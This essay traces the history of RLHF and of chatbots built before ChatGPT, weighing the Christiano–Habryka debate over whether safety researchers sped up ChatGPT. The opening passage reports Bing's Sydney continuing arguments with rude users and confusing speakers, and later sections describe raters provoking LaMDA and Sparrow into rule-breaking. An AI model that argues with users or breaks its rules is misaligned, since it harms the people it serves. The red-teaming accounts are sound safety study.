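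Parakhin also gave a more mundane explanation for some of the failures. In long conversations, Sydney lost track of who had said what. If a user was rude for several turns, it began to predict the user's next message instead of answering, and so continued the argument. The model was mishandling the marks that separate speakers, which SFT normally teaches a model to use. Microsoft hadn't noticed because most people had exchanged only one to three messages with the chatbot, and the company's tests had missed unusual conversations.

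Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to RLHF. It had a more powerful base model and could search the web during a conversation. As news of its behaviour spread, its searches could return articles and posts about Sydney, which became part of the text it was continuing. A version of ChatGPT with the same search feature and the same rushed preparation might have behaved worse than the one OpenAI released.

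Microsoft's quickest fix was to limit each conversation to five turns. That stopped the long conversations in which Sydney behaved worst, but it also made the product less useful. Habryka's prediction that Microsoft would turn to RLHF came at least partly true, although the company changed several other things at the same time. Nobody ran the test that would have settled his argument with Christiano, which was to train Sydney thoroughly with SFT on highly rated dialogues and see whether it still behaved badly.

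Habryka's claim about economic viability fits the events less well. Microsoft released Sydney despite OpenAI's warning and kept it running through the bad publicity. A large company was evidently willing to release a chatbot with serious worst-case failures, at least after ChatGPT's success had made the demand clear. OpenAI had no such precedent in November 2022, when it cited RLHF as one of the measures that made ChatGPT safe enough to release. Without RLHF, OpenAI might have needed more filters, stricter limits or longer testing before releasing it to the public.

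## Which chat and instruction-following models existed outside OpenAI before ChatGPT?

Google, Meta, DeepMind, Anthropic and the start-up Character.AI had all built chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and several research groups had trained models to follow written instructions. Most of these developers did not use RLHF, but DeepMind and Anthropic did, and both employed people who had helped to develop the method at OpenAI. Without RLHF, OpenAI would have had to rely on filters and supervised training, and the models trained without it show how well those methods could work.

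### Early chatbots from Google and Meta

Google researchers introduced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in January 2020. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues trained it only to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversations (*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, 2020). For each reply, Meena generated 20 candidates and sent the one to which it assigned the highest probability.

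The researchers asked raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They needed the second question because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. Averaged over the two questions, people scored 86% and the full version of Meena scored 79%. The public version of Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for humanlike conversation five times, scored 56%. Versions of Meena that predicted text better also scored higher, and differences in prediction accounted for about 93% of the variation in their scores. This fits Christiano's view that earlier chatbots failed mainly because their base models were weak.

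But a model that sounds like a person in conversation isn't necessarily a useful assistant. Meena imitated people on social media, so it also claimed experiences it had never had. In a conversation about favourite islands, it said it had been to Fiji once and hoped the other person would visit again soon, and raters gave the reply full marks.

Meta, then called Facebook, released BlenderBot in April 2020, with up to 9.4 billion parameters. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reports that fine-tuning mattered as well as size. Small models fine-tuned on conversations in which people showed personality, knowledge and empathy could match or beat larger models without this training. According to *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022), BlenderBot appealed to more people than Google's Meena in human evaluations, but it repeated what users said, forgot earlier parts of the conversation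 and got facts wrong. Google kept Meena to itself. Anyone could download BlenderBot, but *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) reports that a 2.7-billion-parameter version took about 30 seconds to produce each reply on the researchers' own computer.

BlenderBot 2 followed in 2021 and could search the web and remember earlier conversations. Meta released the much larger BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022, *BlenderBot 3*) started from OPT-175B, a base model the size of GPT-3 that Meta had made available to researchers. They fine-tuned it to carry out a series of small tasks for each reply: deciding whether to search, writing the search query, picking out a useful passage, looking up stored information about the user, and writing the answer.

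Meta also trained chatbots on human feedback, but without reinforcement learning. In preparatory experiments, paid workers talked to several chatbots, marked replies as good or bad, said which step had gone wrong and wrote a better search query or reply. Workers rated 33.2% of the replies from a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 2 as good. Fine-tuning it on their corrected replies raised this to 40.3%, while fine-tuning it on corrections to whichever step had failed raised it to 42.0%. The best version, which added a method called DIRECTOR, reached 47.0%. DIRECTOR uses a second output of the model to estimate, token by token, whether the reply is heading towards something people would dislike, and steers it away.

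The released BlenderBot 3 used the corrections but not DIRECTOR. Workers rated 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B with examples in its prompt. Shuster and colleagues also compared it with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on questions about recent news. Judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of cases and more specific in 76%, but text-davinci-002 more sensible in 57%. They found the two about equally truthful and interesting. News questions favour a model that can search the web, so BlenderBot 3 probably did worse against text-davinci-002 on the writing and brainstorming that OpenAI's customers mostly wanted.

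### How LaMDA worked

Google's LaMDA was the closest thing to ChatGPT that anyone had built without RLHF. Google announced it in May 2021, and Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, published the details the following January. They made it in several steps:

1. *Predicting text.* Google trained a model with 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words, about 40 times as many as for Meena. The text included ordinary web pages as well as conversations. Training took about 58 days on 1,024 of Google's specialized chips.

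2. *Collecting ratings.* Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA about anything they liked. For each reply, five other workers judged whether it was sensible, specific and interesting. Workers held another 8,000 conversations to test safety, in some of which they tried to provoke harmful replies.

3. *Learning to predict the ratings.* The researchers wrote each rating as text after the reply it described. If someone asked "What's up?" and the reply was "not much", the training example might end with "SENSIBLE 1" or "INTERESTING 0". The same model could then write replies and rate them.

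4. *Selecting better examples.* LaMDA rated 2.5 million turns of conversation from its original training data. The researchers kept the 800,000 that it rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned it to write replies like those.

5. *Choosing a reply.* When a user sent a message, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies and threw out any with a predicted safety below a set threshold. It ranked the rest by 3·P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where each P is the predicted probability that raters would apply that label.

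6. *Checking facts.* LaMDA could then send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and revise its draft. It learned this from about 40,000 turns of conversation in which workers had looked up claims and corrected them.

In one example, LaMDA drafted the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, though he had already been working for half a century before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it replaced this with a true claim about her interest in Japanese flower arranging.

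Raters judged 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible. Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that a model without LaMDA's fine-tuning might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to do as well. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies in which LaMDA made claims about the world. The researchers also had LaMDA play Mount Everest and answer questions about the mountain. Raters found 65% of its messages in that role helpful, compared with 18% for the base model given the same opening line. When a user asked the base model how tall it was, for example, it refused to say.

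Steps 2 and 3 amount to training a reward model, although LaMDA's raters labelled replies one at a time instead of comparing them. The main difference from RLHF is that Google used the predictions to choose training examples and to pick among finished replies, whereas RLHF uses them to change the probability of every reply the model might write.

Choosing among finished replies works well if the model often writes a good one. Suppose it does so with probability p, and the ranking always recognizes a good reply. The chance of finding at least one among n candidates is

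1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single reply has a 10% chance of being good, the best of 16 is good 81% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, the best of 16 is good only 1.6% of the time, so the model needs further training before ranking its replies helps much. Choosing is also expensive, because the system has to write 16 replies to send one. A company that uses RLHF pays for most of the improvement once, during training, and can then send the first reply the model writes. For a free service with millions of users, that would be a large saving.

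LaMDA's fourth step reduced this disadvantage by training the model on people's conversations that it had itself scored highly. This resembled FeedME, the supervised method OpenAI used for text-davinci-002, except that FeedME used the model's own answers that people had rated highly. All this suggests that a developer without RLHF could have built a good chatbot in 2022, though it would have cost more to run or depended more heavily on filters.

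LaMDA still sometimes promised to answer a question later, tried to end conversations early or made up details about the user. Its safety scores also remained well below those of people. The researchers noted that most of the workers who tried to provoke it found common problems but not rare ones. Habryka and Gwern considered this weakness the most important one for a public product.

Two LaMDA researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI. De Freitas had also been lead author of the Meena paper, under the name Daniel Adiwardana. In September 2022 their company opened a website where anyone could talk to fictional characters and imitations of famous people, or create new ones. Character.AI had not published its model's size or training method, but its founders' earlier chatbots had not used RLHF. Its launch is the clearest sign that a small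 company could release a capable chatbot to the public before ChatGPT without using the safety researchers' work.

### Turning datasets into instructions

Other researchers were teaching models to follow instructions, without trying to make them converse. They relied mainly on the hundreds of datasets that academics had already built to test language software. A typical dataset might hold thousands of film reviews, each labeled by whether the reviewer liked the film. Researchers turned it into instructions by writing a template such as "Read this review and say whether the writer would recommend the film", inserting each review and converting the label to "yes" or "no". They wrote several differently worded templates for each dataset to keep the model from depending on one phrasing. They then mixed dozens or hundreds of datasets and fine-tuned a model on all of them with ordinary SFT.

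*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes FLAN, a Google model meant to follow instructions for tasks it had never seen. Before testing FLAN on one kind of task, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another, the researchers removed every dataset involving that kind of task from the training data.

*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (April 2021) was an early example of this approach. Its researchers collected the instructions given to crowdworkers who helped create a handful of existing datasets, divided them into 61 tasks, and gave them to a small language model. They called the collection Natural Instructions and believed they were the first to show that instructions help a model with new tasks.

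FLAN followed in September 2021, on a much larger scale. Google fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model, the same base model it used for LaMDA, on more than 60 datasets. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets covering kinds of task it had not been fine-tuned on. On six of them, it did much better than GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples. However, the same training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks.

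A month later BigScience, an international research collaboration, released T0, which had only 11 billion parameters. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that T0 often outperformed models many times its size, up to 16 times according to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023). T0's base model had a different design from FLAN's, which may explain why instruction tuning helped T0 at a size where it barely helped FLAN. BigScience published the model, the prompt templates and the tool for writing them, so anyone could build on the work.

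In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gathered more than 1,600 tasks with contributors from about 20 institutions, and used them to train an open model called Tk-Instruct. In October 2022 Google trained PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter base model, on a larger collection of 1,836 tasks, which included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. This raised PaLM's average score on a range of tests by 9.4 percentage points. Google did not release the resulting model, Flan-PaLM, but it did release a smaller relative, Flan-T5. According to the catalogue in *Transformer models* (2023), Flan-T5 came in five sizes up to 11 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed commercial use.

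None of this work needed reinforcement learning or human comparisons. By the time ChatGPT was released, a company with no connection to the safety researchers could download an instruction-following model and the data to train a better one.

### How these models compared with InstructGPT

OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 collections nearly 80% of the time. Most of the evidence suggests that this was due to the choice of training examples rather than an advantage of RLHF over instruction tuning.

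Ouyang and colleagues also compared each model with their supervised baseline. The baseline beat the FLAN version about 70% of the time and the T0 version about 73%, while InstructGPT beat the baseline 73% of the time. So replacing academic datasets with good answers to realistic requests improved the model about as much as the later training on comparisons did. On average, the FLAN and T0 versions did no better than GPT-3 with a few well-chosen examples in its prompt.

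Academic tasks did not match customers' requests, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that public datasets were also not varied enough, at least in the things real users ask about. They thought the best instruction-following model would learn from both public datasets and customers' requests.

The comparison has other limits. OpenAI did not test Google's FLAN or BigScience's T0 but trained its own versions on the public data. It did help these versions by choosing the snapshot of each that its own reward model scored highest. But the test requests came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had typed them into an early version of InstructGPT, and the judges included people who had supplied InstructGPT's training data. Models trained to classify sentences and answer short questions were likely to do worse under these conditions.

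Wang and colleagues found the opposite on their own collection of tasks. Their 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by more than nine points on unseen tasks. They scored answers by how closely the wording matched a reference answer, which favors brief, literal responses. Each team's model did better on the kind of request it had trained on, but OpenAI's requests were the better guide for a public chatbot.

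### DeepMind's assistants

DeepMind's first large chatbot had no fine-tuning. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind put a sample conversation before each user's message to Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters. In the sample, Gopher was polite, answered questions and explained that it was a language model, and the base model tended to continue in the same manner. Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early RLHF work on language, was a senior author of the paper.

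DeepMind began using RLHF with GopherCite, which it published in March 2022. GopherCite answered questions and supported each answer with a quotation from a web page. Software checked that the quotation was exact, and people judged whether it supported the answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes training a reward model on those judgements, then using it to choose among candidate answers and to train GopherCite by reinforcement learning. Raters found about 80% of its answers to factual questions plausible and well supported. When GopherCite declined the third of questions whose answers the reward model scored lowest, the figure rose to about 90%.

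Sparrow, from September 2022, was much closer to ChatGPT. It started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model, with a prompt like Gopher's (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Irving was the paper's last author, a position that usually indicates seniority.

Raters picked the best of several possible replies. In a separate task, each received one of 23 rules, such as a rule against making threats or claiming to have feelings, and tried to get Sparrow to break it. The team trained separate reward models to predict preferences and broken rules, and used both in reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle as the model improved, following Stiennon and colleagues. Unlike OpenAI, they applied reinforcement learning to the prompted base model without SFT first.

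Raters preferred Sparrow to versions that used only a prompt, only supervised training or only a choice among candidate replies. This preference is some of the best evidence from outside OpenAI that RLHF beat the alternatives in a chatbot. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. When it used a web search to answer a factual question, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time.

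Glaese and colleagues report that the prompted Chinchilla model seldom produced language they considered harmful unless users were trying to provoke it. It often broke the rules on helpfulness and accuracy, such as staying on topic, not repeating itself and not claiming to have a body. Much of what DeepMind gained from RLHF was therefore ordinary reliability. But the researchers also had Irving's original purpose in mind, and suggested that future versions might use debate to help people judge an assistant's answers.

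### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic published its first work on a chatbot, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in December 2021. Amanda Askell, who had worked on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI, was the lead author. She and her colleagues proposed that a helpful, honest and harmless assistant would be a good test bed for alignment research, and began with simple methods such as prompting. They also found that models learned to tell good answers from bad ones much better when trained on ranked comparisons than when trained to imitate good ones.

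Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then applied RLHF to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Anthropic updated its models about once a week with new feedback, so the workers were always judging something close to the latest version. It collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and for harmlessness it asked workers to write messages likely to provoke a harmful reply, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper. Anthropic was therefore already working on refusals, which OpenAI had left for later with InstructGPT.

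The team noticed a regularity in how the models changed during training. The gain in reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the drift from the starting model:

r(π) − r(π_ref) ≈ c · √D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(π) is the average reward-model score of the trained model's replies, and c is a constant that depends on the models. Doubling the gain takes about four times the drift, so the first improvements require little drift and later ones increasingly strain the reward model. A developer can use a relation like this to predict the effect of more training.

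Bai and colleagues report that RLHF improved their larger models on almost all language tests and did not interfere with training for special skills such as programming, a better result than the "alignment tax" on InstructGPT. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and did about as well as before when it contained some, but smaller models did worse on many tests after RLHF. FLAN had shown the same pattern with instruction tuning. A safety researcher could welcome the result, because it meant that developers of large models would lose little by making them better behaved. RLHF also made large models more attractive as products.

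### Why most of them stayed out of public view

Google worried about what its chatbots might say. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that De Freitas and Shazeer had pushed to release their chatbot and that executives had repeatedly refused, at least once because it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. The LaMDA paper presents the system as a recipe for eventually making products and warns that users may attribute a personality to a chatbot. Five months after the paper appeared, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that he thought LaMDA was sentient, and Google put him on leave. In August 2022, the company began letting selected people try LaMDA through an app that limited them to a few narrow activities.

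Meta took the opposite approach with BlenderBot 3 and put it on a website open to adults in the United States. It added a separate program to catch unsafe messages, and the chatbot changed the subject when the program caught one. Users flagged only 0.16% of the large model's first 9,197 messages, about 15, as rude or inappropriate. But reporters quickly got it to insult Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and to repeat false claims about the 2020 presidential election, and those replies made the news. Meta defended the experiment and kept the site running.

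Meta's next release went worse. *Galactica* (2022) introduced a 120-billion-parameter model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and databases. The model did better than much larger ones on some mathematics tests. Meta opened a public demonstration in mid-November 2022, and scientists soon posted examples of fluent, authoritative-sounding articles it had written that were false or absurd. Meta closed the demonstration after three days, less than two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Galactica was not a chatbot and Meta had presented it as a tool for science, so users held it to a higher standard of accuracy than they later applied to ChatGPT.

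Anthropic trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it thought that demonstrating a very capable system could do so even without publishing the methods. It began to offer Claude more widely once other companies had released systems nearly as good.

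Anthropic made this statement in the month it launched Claude as a product, so it had an interest in describing the delay as restraint. The company was a year old and may also have lacked the staff and computing power to serve the public. Still, it had a working assistant months before ChatGPT and did not release it, which is consistent with its stated reason. If OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out because they had heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, the delay may have achieved less than Anthropic hoped.

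These cases only partly support Habryka's argument that companies need RLHF to make a chatbot safe enough to release. Meta suffered from the rare bad answers that RLHF is supposed to prevent, and Google feared them. But Meta and Character.AI released chatbots to the public without any known use of RLHF, while DeepMind and Anthropic had RLHF-trained assistants and did not release them publicly. A company's attitude to risk seems to have affected its decision to release at least as much as its training method did.

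### Who used RLHF

| Model | Date | Largest size (parameters) | Who could use it before December 2022 | Used RLHF? | Shared people or methods with the safety researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Google only | No | None known |
| BlenderBot 1 (Meta) | April 2020 | 9.4 billion | Anyone | No | None known |
| Natural Instructions models | April 2021 | 140 million | Anyone | No | None known |
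| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | 137 billion | Selected testers | No | Similar use of predicted ratings |
| BlenderBot 2 (Meta) | July 2021 | 2.7 billion | Anyone | No | None known |
| FLAN (Google) | September 2021 | 137 billion | Google only; data public | No | None known |
| T0 (BigScience) | October 2021 | 11 billion | Anyone | No | None known |
| GopherCite (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 280 billion | DeepMind only | Yes | Yes, including Irving |
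| Tk-Instruct | April 2022 | 11 billion | Anyone | No | None known |
| Anthropic's assistant | April 2022 | 52 billion | Anthropic and its testers | Yes | Yes, including Amodei and Brown |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | 175 billion | US adults; smaller versions open to anyone | No | Human feedback, but supervised |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | Not published | Anyone | Not published | None known |
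| Sparrow (DeepMind) | September 2022 | 70 billion | DeepMind only | Yes | Yes, including Irving |
| Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5 (Google) | October 2022 | 540 billion | Anyone, for Flan-T5 | No | None known |

The three assistants trained with RLHF came from companies that employed people who had co-written OpenAI's early papers on the method. DeepMind employed Irving. Six people wrote the 2017 paper, and three of them, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked on it at DeepMind, although Leike had since moved to OpenAI. Two of the others, Amodei and Tom Brown, co-founded Anthropic.

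Google's and Meta's chatbot teams knew about RLHF but took a different approach, perhaps because supervised training was simpler and was still bringing large improvements. Shuster and colleagues cite both InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, and mention having users rank possible replies as one way to learn from them. Safety researchers were also not the only ones working on the general idea. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier projects, several of them from other groups, that used human feedback as a reward for dialogue, translation and story writing.

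One explanation for the pattern is that RLHF was hard to get working from papers alone, so it spread with the people who knew how to manage raters and keep training stable. Another is that companies with a strong interest in safety hired these people and wanted to use their method. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all announced language models trained with RLHF between January and April 2022. If OpenAI's team had not existed in its 2022 form, two other teams would still have been within months of the same result. But without the entire group of researchers who had worked on RLHF together, no known chatbot outside OpenAI would have used RLHF when ChatGPT came out.

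## Would others have adopted RLHF, or something as good, soon anyway?

Others would probably have adopted RLHF or something as good soon anyway, though perhaps not by November 2022. If safety-motivated researchers had never worked on RLHF, a chatbot about as good as ChatGPT would most likely have appeared three to six months later than ChatGPT did. One that used RLHF itself might have come just as early, or more than two years later.

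The safety community's work on RLHF was replaceable if other people knew the idea, had the skill and motive to develop it, and were likely to do so soon. It was also replaceable if a cheaper method would have worked about as well. There is strong evidence that others knew the idea, but much less that anyone outside the safety community was about to use it in a chatbot.

### Earlier work with robots and games

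Programs learned from people's approval long before 2017. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Isbell and colleagues built the first one that learned from both reward and punishment. The program, Cobot, interacted with users in a text-based online world. Kaufmann and colleagues date it to 2001.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, came closer to RLHF. A person watched an agent and scored its actions, and TAMER trained a model to predict the scores. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) explains that TAMER allowed for the delay before a person reacts, then chose whichever action it expected to earn the highest immediate score. It ignored later consequences. This can work if, as TAMER assumes, the person's scores already take those consequences into account, but it leaves all the planning to the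 person.

Another method, COACH, treated a score as a judgement of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. But COACH learned only while somebody was giving feedback, which Christiano and colleagues thought infeasible for Atari games, since these can take an agent thousands of hours to learn.

Research on learning from preferences began in 2011, and by 2017 there was enough of it to fill a survey. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their 2017 algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014. Akrour and colleagues worked on much simpler problems. Their robots had four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), compared with dozens in the 2017 experiments. They also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features they had chosen by hand.

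Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour. The 2017 team used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Their use of clips closely followed a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues, who had tested the method only on simulated feedback.

The main advance in 2017 was therefore making a known idea work with modern neural networks. Somebody else would probably have done this soon. Lambert reports that a version of TAMER with neural networks appeared one year later.

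### Earlier work with language

Researchers in machine translation came to the idea separately. In July 2017, a month after Christiano and colleagues released their paper, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback" in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. They had almost certainly started their work before the Christiano paper came out.

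Their reasons were practical. A bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one, and Facebook was already asking users to rate its translations from one to five stars. Other groups had used reinforcement learning to improve translation and summarization, but with automatic scores as the reward. BLEU, for example, measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

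Nguyen and colleagues did not use human feedback either. They made BLEU scores coarser, noisier and more biased, basing the noise on ratings that people had given to 7,200 sentences. Their system still improved. The task was hard because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token sentences, and the system receives a rating for only one of them. It had to start from a model that could already translate fairly well.

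Real ratings were harder to use. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) describes an earlier attempt to improve an online shop's translations of product titles using 148,000 star ratings from users. The attempt failed, apparently because the ratings were unreliable, and the researchers turned to clues from users' searches instead.

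For the new experiment, the team recruited university students who knew German and English well. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, while another 14 compared translations in pairs. The team trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train a translation system by reinforcement learning, which raised the system's score by more than one point on the 100-point BLEU scale. A small number of careful ratings had worked after a very large number of careless ones had failed. OpenAI's team learned the same lesson between its 2019 and 2020 papers.

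Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry model on the comparisons, but it judged translations less accurately than the model trained on ratings. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the students in both groups scored about 0.23, but agreement on the ratings rose to 0.28 after the researchers corrected for some students being harsher than others. Without the safety researchers, the field might have developed a form of RLHF that relied on ratings instead of comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues cite the 2017 paper, so their work was not fully independent of it, but they were continuing a line of translation research that predated it.

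Two more projects followed in 2019. Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on signs of approval in people's conversations with them, such as positive replies. Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on about 2,500 human-rated news summaries, then used it to train a summarizer by reinforcement learning. They published in September, the same month as Ziegler and colleagues.

Before the Ziegler paper, other researchers had already combined reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human judgements, in both translation and summarization. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, RLHF Book, lists the Ziegler paper as the "first RLHF on language models", which is fair if it means large, general-purpose models like GPT-2.

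None of these groups tried to make one model do whatever a user asked, and none collected new judgements on the scale of OpenAI's summarization project. There were also few such groups. In November 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* still described how best to learn from real-world human feedback as "scarcely researched".

### Who else could have done it

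Christiano's main candidate for who would have adopted RLHF or something similar anyway is John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, and Christiano thinks GPT-3's success would have drawn him to language models even if nobody had worked on RLHF. Christiano also thinks Schulman had similar taste in research and would obviously have built RLHF "or something else equally good".

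Oliver Habryka objected that Schulman was motivated by safety too. Habryka believed Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial products. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman's account of why he turned to language models and chatbots supports Christiano's view.

But Schulman's willingness to do the work doesn't show how quickly he could have done it. His group inherited training data, methods and experienced colleagues from the alignment team. Without them, he would have had to learn how to manage raters and keep a reward model from going wrong, which had taken that team years to learn.

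OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Customers struggled to get GPT-3 to do what they wanted, and somebody at the company would have tried to fix this. Christiano recalls talking to many people at OpenAI before he began his own work on RLHF, and he thinks somebody was almost certain to try reinforcement learning on language models. He has a stake in the answer, but OpenAI did employ many reinforcement learning specialists, which supports his view.

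The evidence from laboratories other than OpenAI favours Habryka. He argued in early 2023 that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, excluding Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He did not mention DeepMind, which had trained two assistants with RLHF, but its effort also included people who had helped develop RLHF.

Google and Meta had large language models, reinforcement learning specialists and human ratings. They could read OpenAI's summarization paper from September 2020 and its InstructGPT paper from March 2022, but their chatbot teams still had not used RLHF when ChatGPT came out. They probably would not have invented RLHF sooner without those papers, since they had not adopted it even after the papers were published.

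### How soon they would have acted

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". He thought that OpenAI's team did the work before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have done it once it became commercially important.

Habryka argued that this was not inevitable, saying that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, from June 2020 to the end of November 2022. The extra year strengthens his argument about competitors, who had longer to build something similar and still did not. But it weakens his claim that RLHF was the main difference between the two products, since the base models had more time to improve. For Google, a fairer starting point is May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, when it announced LaMDA, a strong chatbot of its own.

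Habryka also recalled Christiano arguing before ChatGPT that RLHF probably couldn't make language models much more profitable, though Habryka said he might be misremembering. If it could, the argument went, people who cared mainly about capabilities would already have been working on it, and they weren't.

This reasoning assumes that companies quickly find valuable research ideas. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that research becomes efficient only under heavy competition, but few people worked on the most advanced models, and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. The post's example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. People around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread more widely and companies began training models to do it.

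The history of DPO, the simpler way to learn from comparisons, also suggests that useful ideas can go unused for years when few people have a reason to try them. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers knew they could train directly on human feedback without a reward model, but for a long time hardly anyone did.

Karen Hao's reporting also suggests there was little urgency. She concluded that even in Silicon Valley, no other companies or investors put practically unlimited money into scaling until after ChatGPT. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for.

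This evidence is about building huge models, which takes far more computing than RLHF. The reinforcement learning for InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training, so a company could have tried it without betting its future on language models. But companies that did not yet see chatbots as important products had little reason to perfect one.

Other companies adopted RLHF quickly once they had a reason to. Microsoft was using it on Bing's chatbot by March 2023, and in July Meta released Llama 2, also trained with RLHF. Both could draw on OpenAI's published methods, and Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, so a company starting from scratch would have needed longer.

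ChatGPT created much of this demand, which complicates Christiano's claim that others would have acted when RLHF began to matter. If ChatGPT depended on RLHF, removing RLHF might also have delayed other companies' demand for it. But the delay would probably have been short. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022, and Christiano expected people to notice by its release, if not before, how good language models had become.

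### Whether something cheaper would have served

Christiano thought that if RLHF had failed to catch on, the most likely reason would be that "hackier alternatives" worked just as well, not that nobody had tried it.

In 2022 OpenAI could have used Schulman's repeated rounds of editing, or generated several replies and picked one, as Google did with LaMDA. Each option would have meant more human work, higher running costs or a greater risk of embarrassing answers.

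Better models would also have made human feedback easier to imitate. Christiano says his team discussed whether a capable model could predict people's judgements without new specialized data. Anthropic published a version of this idea in December 2022, using an AI model to judge which replies were less harmful. The paper came slightly too late for ChatGPT. Anthropic had also already worked extensively with RLHF, so the paper is weak evidence of what others would have done without that experience.

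A substitute for RLHF would have shortened the delay to a good chatbot even if it didn't make RLHF itself arrive any sooner, because the public had no reason to care how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

### If the harm was replaceable, so was the benefit

People who defend RLHF research cannot claim both that others would have caused the same harm anyway and that its benefits depended on the safety researchers. Habryka made a version of this complaint. He wrote that in his conversations before ChatGPT, people justified the work partly by saying that it might well not happen otherwise.

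Christiano said before ChatGPT's release that companies were adopting RLHF faster than they otherwise would. He was answering a safety researcher who suggested leaving the method to companies, since they would need it anyway to avoid embarrassing products. This would let safety researchers work on the problems RLHF would not solve.

Another critic turned the complaint into a dilemma for Christiano. If others would have done the same work, it had no net effect, and if they would not have, it did harm by speeding up capabilities. The second half doesn't follow. Suppose the research brought RLHF forward by D years, and each year of having it early produced a safety benefit b and a harm h. Then

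net effect = D · (b − h)

The benefit and the harm both disappear if D is zero and are both large if D is large, so even with a large D, the result depends on which is greater.

Christiano replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. He argued that, by the critic's reasoning, scaling up language models would not have affected AI progress either, because somebody else would have done it eventually. He thought having RLHF early let researchers start on the next problem earlier. He also thought it steered developers towards a cleaner method that let them change what the model was rewarded for.

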